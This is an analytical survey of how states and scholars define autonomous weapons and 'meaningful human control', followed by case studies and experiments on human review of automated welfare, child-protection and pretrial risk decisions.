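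The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise a weapon in real time or control it by setting limits on its operation in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. The policy also opposes weapons without such involvement, and states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

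This covers many more weapons than the 2017 definition, but requires less of the person than critics wanted. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) record that the ministry's advisers discussed the "subtle change of focus" and named "bounded autonomy" as a key way to manage the concerns. The British campaign group Article 36, in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, welcomed the recognition that there is a line machines should not cross but complained of a lack of detail. In September a member of the House of Lords asked how officers would get operational guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

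The most detailed guidance came in November 2024 with the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal directive on military AI. The directive rejects the idea of listing acceptable and unacceptable systems. Whether a system complies depends on how it works and how people use it, so the ministry expects that almost any concept could be made acceptable with enough changes. The aim is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement appropriate to the context.

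The directive requires each project to set out, for every agreed context of use, where humans are involved and who is responsible, and to re-examine this if the context changes. The ministry must also understand the conditions in which the AI works reliably and constrain its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. Engineers must analyse which tasks belong to people and which to machines, to ensure that people stay in control of the effects. AI that contributes to the physical use of force receives special attention, and the most serious ethical risks are referred to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers.

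The requirements in JSP 936 are formally compulsory, but a project that cannot meet some of them may "tailor" them after assessing the extra risk. The cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state". That description is candid, but it makes the document hard for outsiders to use as a standard for judging a particular weapon.

### China's five characteristics

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). A few days earlier, China had published a position paper with a definition of these weapons that Lawfare called very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five characteristics in that definition and attaches consequences to them.

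China proposes a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that have all five of the following characteristics, on the model of the existing ban on blinding lasers. The first is lethality. The second is autonomy, meaning that people neither intervene nor exercise control during the entire task. The third is that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts. The fourth is that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. The fifth is "evolution", meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond what people expect. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law and let people suspend them at any time. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating these.

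Probably no military would want a weapon with all five characteristics. The fourth alone would make the weapon unlawful, because the principle of distinction already forbids attacks that ignore who the target is. The ban would therefore prohibit little that existing law permits.

A weapon can also fall into neither category. A Harpy without an abort link attacks only certain radars and does not learn, so it lacks the fourth and fifth characteristics and falls outside the proposed ban. But nobody can suspend it at any time, so it does not fit the acceptable category either. China says its list is "not limited to" these five characteristics, which leaves some room to add others, but the paper does not resolve this case.

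### France and the limits set by command

France distinguishes fully from partially autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2021 opinion, the defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those on attacking targets, exceed the limits set for its use, and act without commanders having assessed the situation. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon may identify and attack targets by itself, within limits of time and place that commanders set, as long as the commanders continue to assess the situation and monitor the weapon.

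The French Constitutional Council had applied nearly the same test to self-learning government algorithms in 2018. Under both tests, a machine may apply rules without human involvement, but not write them. This sets a high threshold for classifying a weapon as fully autonomous. A missile that attacks every radar of a certain type without a person approving the strike is only partially autonomous if its target list stays fixed.

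### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States preferred shared practices to a negotiated definition. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (United States, 2017) recommended that states identify characteristics of these weapons instead of agreeing on a definition. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a final text that November. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration.

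States that endorse the declaration should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, including in weapons. They should also conduct legal reviews, train personnel to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration is not legally binding, and it neither bans any weapon nor requires a person to approve a strike. The February version called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

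### The missile under each rule

The table applies each text to a Harpy without an abort link, as if the state concerned wanted to acquire it.

| Rule | Does it cover the missile? | What must a person do, and when? | Can anyone waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | Yes, as an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions | Senior officials approve it before development and before fielding; the commander takes appropriate care when launching it | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent need, but not the judgement standard |
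| British policy, 2022 | Yes, because it identifies, selects and attacks targets | Set its operating limits before launch, since nobody can supervise it afterwards | The policy has no waiver, but the government can replace it |
| British JSP 936, 2024 | Only if its software counts as AI | Set out who exercises control and how, before use and again if the context changes | Projects can tailor requirements they cannot meet |
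| Chinese proposal, 2022 | Not by the ban; it also fails the test for acceptable weapons | Be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | It is only a proposal, and states would choose their own rules for acceptable weapons |
| French distinction, 2021 | As a partially autonomous weapon, which France permits | Assess the situation, set limits of time and place before launch, and follow its use | It is national policy, which the government can change |
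| Political Declaration, 2023 | Probably, if its autonomous functions count as military AI | Senior officials oversee it; trained personnel take appropriate care when using it | It has no binding force, so states need no waiver |

None of these texts clearly forbids the missile. The strictest condition in the table is China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which is surprising given how little China would ban.

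### Whether the threshold is too high

Critics argue that states define "autonomous" so narrowly that the term excludes the weapons they already have or are about to build. Some states have been open about this. Russia (2018), for example, proposed that existing highly automated military systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons.

Two recent drones provide a test of the criticism. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more disputed. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer says that a person performs its precision strikes. If the reports are right, both drones were autonomous by the American definition. Neither would fall under China's ban unless it also attacked indiscriminately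 and expanded its own capabilities, and neither would be fully autonomous in the French sense if it followed fixed rules. Britain's 2017 definition would probably have excluded them too.

The criticism is right about the Chinese, French and earlier British definitions, but not about the American one, which covers many weapons and imposes only a review. States have tended to combine a broad definition with mild requirements, or a ban with a narrow definition. This is understandable, because a ban that used the American definition without exceptions would prohibit the Patriot's automatic mode. China similarly warns that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence.

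The states reply that the right form of control depends on context. Setting limits in advance may be enough for a ship's defences on the open sea, where the only objects approaching at several times the speed of sound are missiles. The same limits would be inadequate for a drone searching a road that ambulances also use. This is a convincing reason to vary what a person must do, but a poor reason to exclude a weapon from the definition, because nobody then has to check whether the control over that weapon suits the context. A state can define the weapons broadly and still vary the human role, as Britain did in its 2022 policy.

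A flexible standard depends heavily on who decides what is appropriate, and in both Washington and London the ministry that wants the weapon decides. Outsiders have had little chance to check these decisions. Human Rights Watch noted that in 2019 the US Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

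## What "meaningful human control" was taken to require, 2013 to 2021

Outsiders could not check what a defence ministry considered "appropriate", so campaigners proposed their own standard. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy at the time. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the doctrine, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of humanitarian law.

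The promise and the doctrine were compatible because somebody always sets some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission, so "human control" without a qualifier ruled out no autonomous weapon. Article 36 proposed narrowing the term with three conditions. First, the operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for treating a particular object as a target. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

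These conditions apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely effects.

The group also rejected the ministry's view of proportionality as a hard problem for software to solve. No formula determines when expected civilian harm becomes excessive, so commanders have to make a moral judgement. In the group's view, the law has force because people who could break it choose not to.

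In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war" and asked states to suspend work on lethal robots. Of 26 states, only Britain replied that existing law was enough, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By May 2014, when states first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, "meaningful human control" was a major theme.

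However, many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that these speakers might mean control over weapon systems, over the functions of selecting and attacking targets, or over individual attacks. These meanings lead to different conclusions about the Harpy. Its crew controls the launch but not the selection of the target, and whether the commander controls the attack depends on how much the commander knows about the radars in the area and what is next to them.

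### Competing lists of conditions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to derive a definition from how armed forces already fight. Both worked on the Pentagon's policy at different times. They imagine a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires every shot but has no idea what the weapon will hit. The pilot in Scharre's homing missile example also relies on signals from a machine, but not on those alone. A useful definition has to exclude the person with the button and include the pilot.

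They draw three components of meaningful human control from cases like these: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; operators have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful; and good design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon's use. None of these requires a way to stop the weapon after launch, so a commander with good intelligence about the area could meet all three with a Harpy.

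The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academic experts, had asked for much more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have attacked without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever recall a stone from a sling. They are right that "full" awareness is unrealistic, but the argument about recall is weaker. A stone lands within seconds, while a loitering missile may search long enough for civilians to arrive beside the radar it is targeting. The Center for a New American Security (2015), the think tank that published their paper, told the Geneva talks that its points described control over weapons that are *not* autonomous. It took no position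 on whether states should adopt the concept.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, brought back the ability to intervene in a looser form. Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. The paper lists four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another machine may intervene in place of a human. The definition can therefore accommodate a ship's missile defences, but it no longer requires a human to intervene.

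Roff and Moyes are stricter about the level of command. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, from the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns and wars. Roff and Moyes require control at the tactical level because it is the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement. Under their rule, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks in it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a new human order. They concede that the law does not settle how long one attack can last or how far apart its targets can be. A drone that hunts tanks across a province for a day breaks their rule only if the hunt counts as more than one attack.

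Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give part of an answer. Their report came from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC. In their view an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is then in direct danger. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in that environment, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. Three kinds of measures help to achieve this:

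- limits on the weapon, such as its types of target, area and duration of operation, and an automatic shutdown if it leaves that area;
- control over the environment, such as exclusion zones at sea, or barriers and warnings on land;
- human–machine interaction, meaning that trained people supervise the weapon and can veto its actions or switch it off.

When one kind of measure is weak, the others need to be stronger. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, for example, the user needs tighter limits on targets. After working through fictional scenarios at a workshop in 2019, the project found that no single combination suits every situation. Weapons aimed at people probably always need supervision or direct remote control, since a soldier may surrender at any moment. For weapons aimed at equipment, the other two kinds of measures may be enough in a few narrow circumstances.

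Supervision can take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to operate robots safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nv is the number of vehicles, Np is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people, and fifty would need 101. A military that wants swarms in order to save personnel is unlikely to accept this ratio, so it would have to rely on limits on the weapon and the environment.

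| List | What must the person know? | Must it be possible to stop the weapon? | Would a Harpy without an abort link pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | The area, aim and effects, and why a particular object is a target | Not stated | Doubtful, since nobody knows which radar it will choose |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes | Always | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | No | Yes, with good intelligence about the area |
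| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | The intended outcome, the technology and the context | Yes, but a machine may do it | Only with an automatic safeguard, and if the flight is a single attack |
| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Enough to be reasonably certain of the effects | Yes, except in very predictable settings | Possibly, for a short time in a small area without civilians |

### Tracking and tracing

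The lists give conditions for control but no general theory of what control is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had called the kind of control needed for moral responsibility "guidance control". It requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons, and that the process be the person's own. A person with agoraphobia who sees good reason to help someone in the street but cannot go outside fails the first condition. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the process responds to someone else's reasons. But a decision made by tossing a coin is still the person's own if they knowingly chose to make it that way.

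Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of control from one person's mind to a machine together with the people who design and use it. They translate Fischer and Ravizza's conditions into "tracking" and "tracing", and hold that meaningful human control requires both.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. For example, a weapon that must detect children near a target would have to register them if they were present and register none if they were absent. Its behaviour must also change accordingly, because the presence of children gives the commander a reason to hold fire. The system has to be reliable enough for its purpose, but it need not be infallible.

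A system can give the right answers so far without tracking the right thing. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink and drive.

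A weapon can fail the tracing test even when everyone involved means well. Its programmers may know its weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon then fails because tracing requires at least one person who both knows its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for it.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radars with a Harpy but also to spare civilians. If an ambulance stopped beside a radar, the commander would have a reason to call off the attack, but the missile would dive anyway. The Harpy therefore fails the tracking condition wherever this could happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to achieve tracking by shaping the environment, so the commander could meet the condition by using the Harpy only where no civilian can enter during its flight. If the commander knows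 that the missile can't detect civilians, accepts responsibility, and launches it in the reasonable but mistaken belief that the area is empty, the launch meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition.

On their account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and still uses it for an unlawful attack meets both conditions. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad ones, and the commander understands what it will do. An attack under meaningful human control can therefore still be unlawful, but it is clear who is guilty.

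MiDAS fails the tracking condition more plainly. The relevant reason for accusing someone of fraud is that they meant to deceive, but the system responded to mismatches in records. It would have accused the same claimant if the mismatch had been an honest mistake, much as the classifier would have called the husky a wolf. It would meet the tracing condition only if some programmer or official understood this problem and knew that claimants could hold them responsible for the accusations.

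In the reverse case, a system meets tracking but fails tracing. Michigan could, for example, replace MiDAS with software that met tracking because it reliably separated deceit from error and took account of new evidence. The software would still fail tracing if the agency's officials accepted responsibility for it but had no way to learn how it worked, while the supplier's engineers understood it but regarded its use as the agency's business. Claimants would be better off than under MiDAS, but if a change in benefit rules made the software unreliable, nobody would be both able to notice and under pressure to act.

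The theory's weak point is the word "relevant", because the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, or which ones. If the relevant reason was the agency's wish to recover money, MiDAS tracked it fairly well. Applying the theory therefore requires first deciding what the system is for. A benefits statute can settle this, but only if its purpose is clear.

### Vagueness, existing law and shared decisions

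Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that nobody knows what it means in practice. Article 36 (2016) said it had always presented the phrase as an approach to structuring the debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credited the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states to talk without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. Rebecca Crootof (2016) saw benefits in an imprecise standard for a new technology but wanted to limit how it could be interpreted, so that it would not weaken existing protections for civilians.

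This defence justifies a vague phrase in negotiations but not in a prohibition. "Excessive" civilian harm is also vague, but soldiers can apply the term because they have training and decades of practice in doing so. "Meaningful human control" had no comparable training or practice behind it, and an engineer could not tell from the phrase alone whether a missile needs an abort link. The engineer could find an answer in the lists above, but it would differ from one list to another.

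Critics also object that the requirement may go beyond existing law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views. One treats meaningful human control as a way of ensuring that people can use weapons lawfully. The other treats it as a separate rule, or as one that was always implicit, so that a weapon without such control would be illegal even if every strike complied with the rest of the law. They name three problems the separate rule might solve: gaps in accountability, the loss of moral responsibility, and weapons that do great harm when they malfunction. They illustrate the accountability gap with the Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war and killed their pilots.

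Article 36 conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control, and gave this as a reason for a treaty. Roff and Moyes added that complying with the law is not enough when its terms can be read broadly. If an "attack" can cover a whole region for a week, one decision at the start could satisfy rules that the drafters intended people to apply to each individual attack.

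The experts at the 2019 workshop disagreed about whether better technology could remove the need for control. If a future weapon distinguished civilians from soldiers more accurately than any human, one camp thought its user would have little left to do during an attack. The other camp would still require human judgement, because it reads the law as addressed to people. Boulanin and colleagues report that both camps still accepted the three kinds of practical measures. The objection is therefore correct about the stronger versions of the idea, but it is a poor argument against a treaty, because states write treaties to add rules, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. The main drawback of a strict rule is that it might forbid the weapon that would harm the fewest civilians.

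Ekelhof also challenges the idea that a single person is in control. Military targeting is a cycle of many steps, and no one person makes the whole decision, even when the weapon is an ordinary bomb. For an air strike on a fixed target, commanders, lawyers and staff may choose and approve the target long before take-off, and the pilot then finds it with the help of sensors and computers.

Horowitz and Scharre accept that people may rely on each other's work, that nobody needs the complete picture, and that each person is accountable for their own part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control need not be close to the strike, but they insist that someone must have both understanding and responsibility, which formal procedures do not guarantee. A general considering an autonomous weapon would have to assess, among other things, whether it can comply with the law where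 it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement seems better, because an organisation can give every employee a well-defined part and still leave a known defect to people who think it is someone else's problem.

Boulanin and colleagues also argue that control at earlier stages is useful but cannot replace control at the point of use, when people can take account of the circumstances of the specific attack.

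### The Red Cross position of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC called on states to adopt new legally binding rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe its position paper as "ground-breaking". It proposed two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons that people design or use to apply force against human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed a combination of limits, which it developed into treaty language in 2026:

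- limits on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- limits on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- requirements for effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

These limits closely follow the measures in the 2020 report, which also gives the reasons for both bans. Users who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot limit its effects as the law requires, which is a particular problem with weapons that keep learning how to select targets after activation. The case against weapons aimed at people combines the ethical argument from respect with the legal problem that a target may surrender.

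The line between people and objects is easier to apply than the word "meaningful", but it does not fit the ethical argument perfectly. The ban would cover a sensor that searches for a soldier but not one that searches for a tank with three soldiers inside. Boulanin and colleagues had acknowledged that attacks on occupied vehicles and buildings raise similar concerns. The legal argument supports the distinction better, because a tank remains a military object as long as it exists.

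The second ban would not cover the Harpy, because it targets radars. The first would cover it unless its user could predict what it would do in the area it searches. "Sufficiently" is no more exact than "meaningful", but it concerns a narrower question that engineers can at least partly answer by testing the weapon.

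## What happened when people had to review automated decisions, 2015 to 2026

Every definition so far assumes that a person in the process makes a difference. Researchers can test this by studying the people who are supposed to exercise control as well as the machines, and the evidence has grown quickly since about 2015. Much of it comes from welfare offices, child protection and criminal justice, where governments have applied automated systems to very large numbers of people and sometimes had to explain the results to an inquiry.

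### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's overview of the official inquiry, traces the scheme to the Department of Human Services and a method called income averaging. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight. The department took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with those reports, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

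Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the comparison showed A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those thirteen fortnights. The method was reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year usually don't have.

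Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The two counts of people may cover different groups. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

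The Robodebt royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. Its proposals included a consistent legal framework for automation and a national body to monitor and audit it (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

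The point about the human element holds only if the reviewer could question the calculation. The calculation itself was wrong, so a caseworker told to apply it would have approved the same debts. A caseworker who had the claimant's payslips and was allowed to rely on them would have seen within minutes that the money was earned in a different part of the year.

Some people did review these debts properly. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019. Tribunal members could cancel the debts of claimants who got as far as the tribunal, but they apparently could not make the department stop raising more debts in the same way,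 and nobody with the power to stop the whole scheme used it in time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. The scores helped determine which claims the authorities treated as incorrect and potentially fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

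One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty concluded that applicants without it received higher risk scores, and described this as racial profiling (DutchNews, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021).

The tax authorities also kept a blacklist, and people on it had no way to find out why they were listed or to defend themselves. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, being on the list raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit. An official who saw both the blacklist entry and the high score could easily have mistaken them for two separate warnings, even though the entry had helped to raise the score.

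Officials were part of the problem in the Dutch case, which is a warning against simply putting people back into the process, as Robodebt might suggest. An audit found that the authorities had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", and a parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. A reviewer with the same bias as the model will tend to confirm its mistakes. Even a fair-minded official will find a risk score hard to check, because it indicates which file to open but not what might be wrong with it.

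Mark Rutte's government resigned over the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the data protection agency fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Profiling for fraud continued afterward. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reported that in May 2026 a commission was urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Polish job centres

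Of the three systems, Poland's has the best documentation of what reviewers did. The labour ministry began planning it in 2012, when the country had more than two million unemployed people, and introduced it in 2014. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how it worked in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A 24-item questionnaire produced two scores for each person, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". The software filled in eight items, such as age, sex and education, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The scores then placed the person in one of three profiles.

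A person's profile determined which help they could apply for, and people in the second profile had the widest choice. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special programmes intended for them. Nobody could appeal against a profile, and some people didn't know they had one.

This was formally decision support because counsellors could change the result, but they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3 percent) had changed a profile at least once, so most offices presumably knew about the option. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned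 the decision.

Counsellors had very little time for each interview. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds a question. A year later, most interviews lasted four minutes or less.

A low override rate can mean that reviewers are failing or that the system is nearly always right. The second explanation is implausible here, because many of the staff who accepted the system's results had little faith in it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed.

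The override rate also leaves out the discretion that counsellors used before the score appeared. Homelessness was not among the questionnaire's 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed a counsellor who would tick "too much competition" for a homeless client if she thought the problem was the missing address, or "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that such a person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors therefore had considerable influence over the outcome, but the records didn't show it, and the unemployed person couldn't see or correct the answers. The ministry had promised nearly the reverse, a standardised assessment with a human check at the end.

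Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to fall into the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

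### Experiments with risk scores

An inquiry can establish what went wrong, but it can't test whether better reviewers would have changed the result. Experiments can vary the conditions and compare people's answers with known outcomes.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied the decision American judges make about whether to release a defendant before trial. They trained a model on the records of 47,141 released defendants, about 30 percent of whom had missed court or been rearrested. The model used age, type of offence, and counts of previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates. It was about as accurate as tools used in real courts. They then asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the risk for 25 defendants each. About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the model's prediction.

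Participants earned more for better estimates, by the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicts 0 percent for a defendant who then behaves well earns 1, while an answer of 50 percent always earns 0.75.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | Harmless defendants wrongly rated as likely to offend or miss court |
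|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the model's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better with the model's predictions than without them, but they would have done better still by copying them. Only 23.7 percent of those who saw the predictions outperformed the model over their 25 cases. More confident participants did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

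Participants also responded to the model's advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When its prediction was higher than the unaided group's average, they moved 68 percent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white ones. They went above the model's prediction in 30 percent of cases with Black defendants and 22 percent with white ones. Green and Chen attribute the second gap mainly to participants double-counting features, such as previous convictions, that the model had already taken into account.

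These results are bad for human oversight, but the task was close to the worst case for it. The participants were laypeople who, apart from race and gender, knew nothing about a defendant that the model did not, whereas a judge at a real hearing can question the defendant. There was also little predictive signal for anyone to find. If the sample resembled the full set of defendants, a person who answered "30 percent" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the participants who had the model's help.

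In a larger experiment the same year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether a better procedure would help. In the experiment, 1,156 participants judged pretrial release cases and 732 did a similar task about loans. Each saw forty cases under one of six conditions. The first group had no model. The second saw only the model's prediction, the third found it already filled in as the default answer, the fourth received an explanation of what had raised or lowered the risk, and the fifth learned the true outcome after each case. The sixth had to make their own prediction before seeing the model's, and could then revise it.

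People did best in both tasks when they made their own decision before seeing the model's prediction. Telling people the outcomes, a simple form of training, produced no reliable improvement over having no model at all. People in every condition failed to judge how accurate the model was or to rely on it more when it was more accurate. The order of the steps matters, and an agency could easily change it, for example by having caseworkers record their view of a file before the software shows its score.

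### The screeners who caught a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions by trained call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. From August 2016 they had a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the tool scored the risk that a child would be removed from home at 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

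A fault in the tool caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a miscalculated score. Deliberately creating such errors for an experiment would be unethical. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers' decisions varied with the correct score as well as the displayed one. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than twelve points too low, a child who should have been in the mandatory group was about as likely to get an investigation as a child correctly labeled as mandatory.

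Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that should not have had it. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear pattern for overestimates. This asymmetry may be reasonable in child protection, where a missed case can be fatal, but it can also put families through needless investigations.

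The comparison so far is between the workers and the corrected model, which could itself be wrong. The results of the investigations give some independent evidence that the workers had apparently noticed real signs of trouble. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15 percent of the rest.

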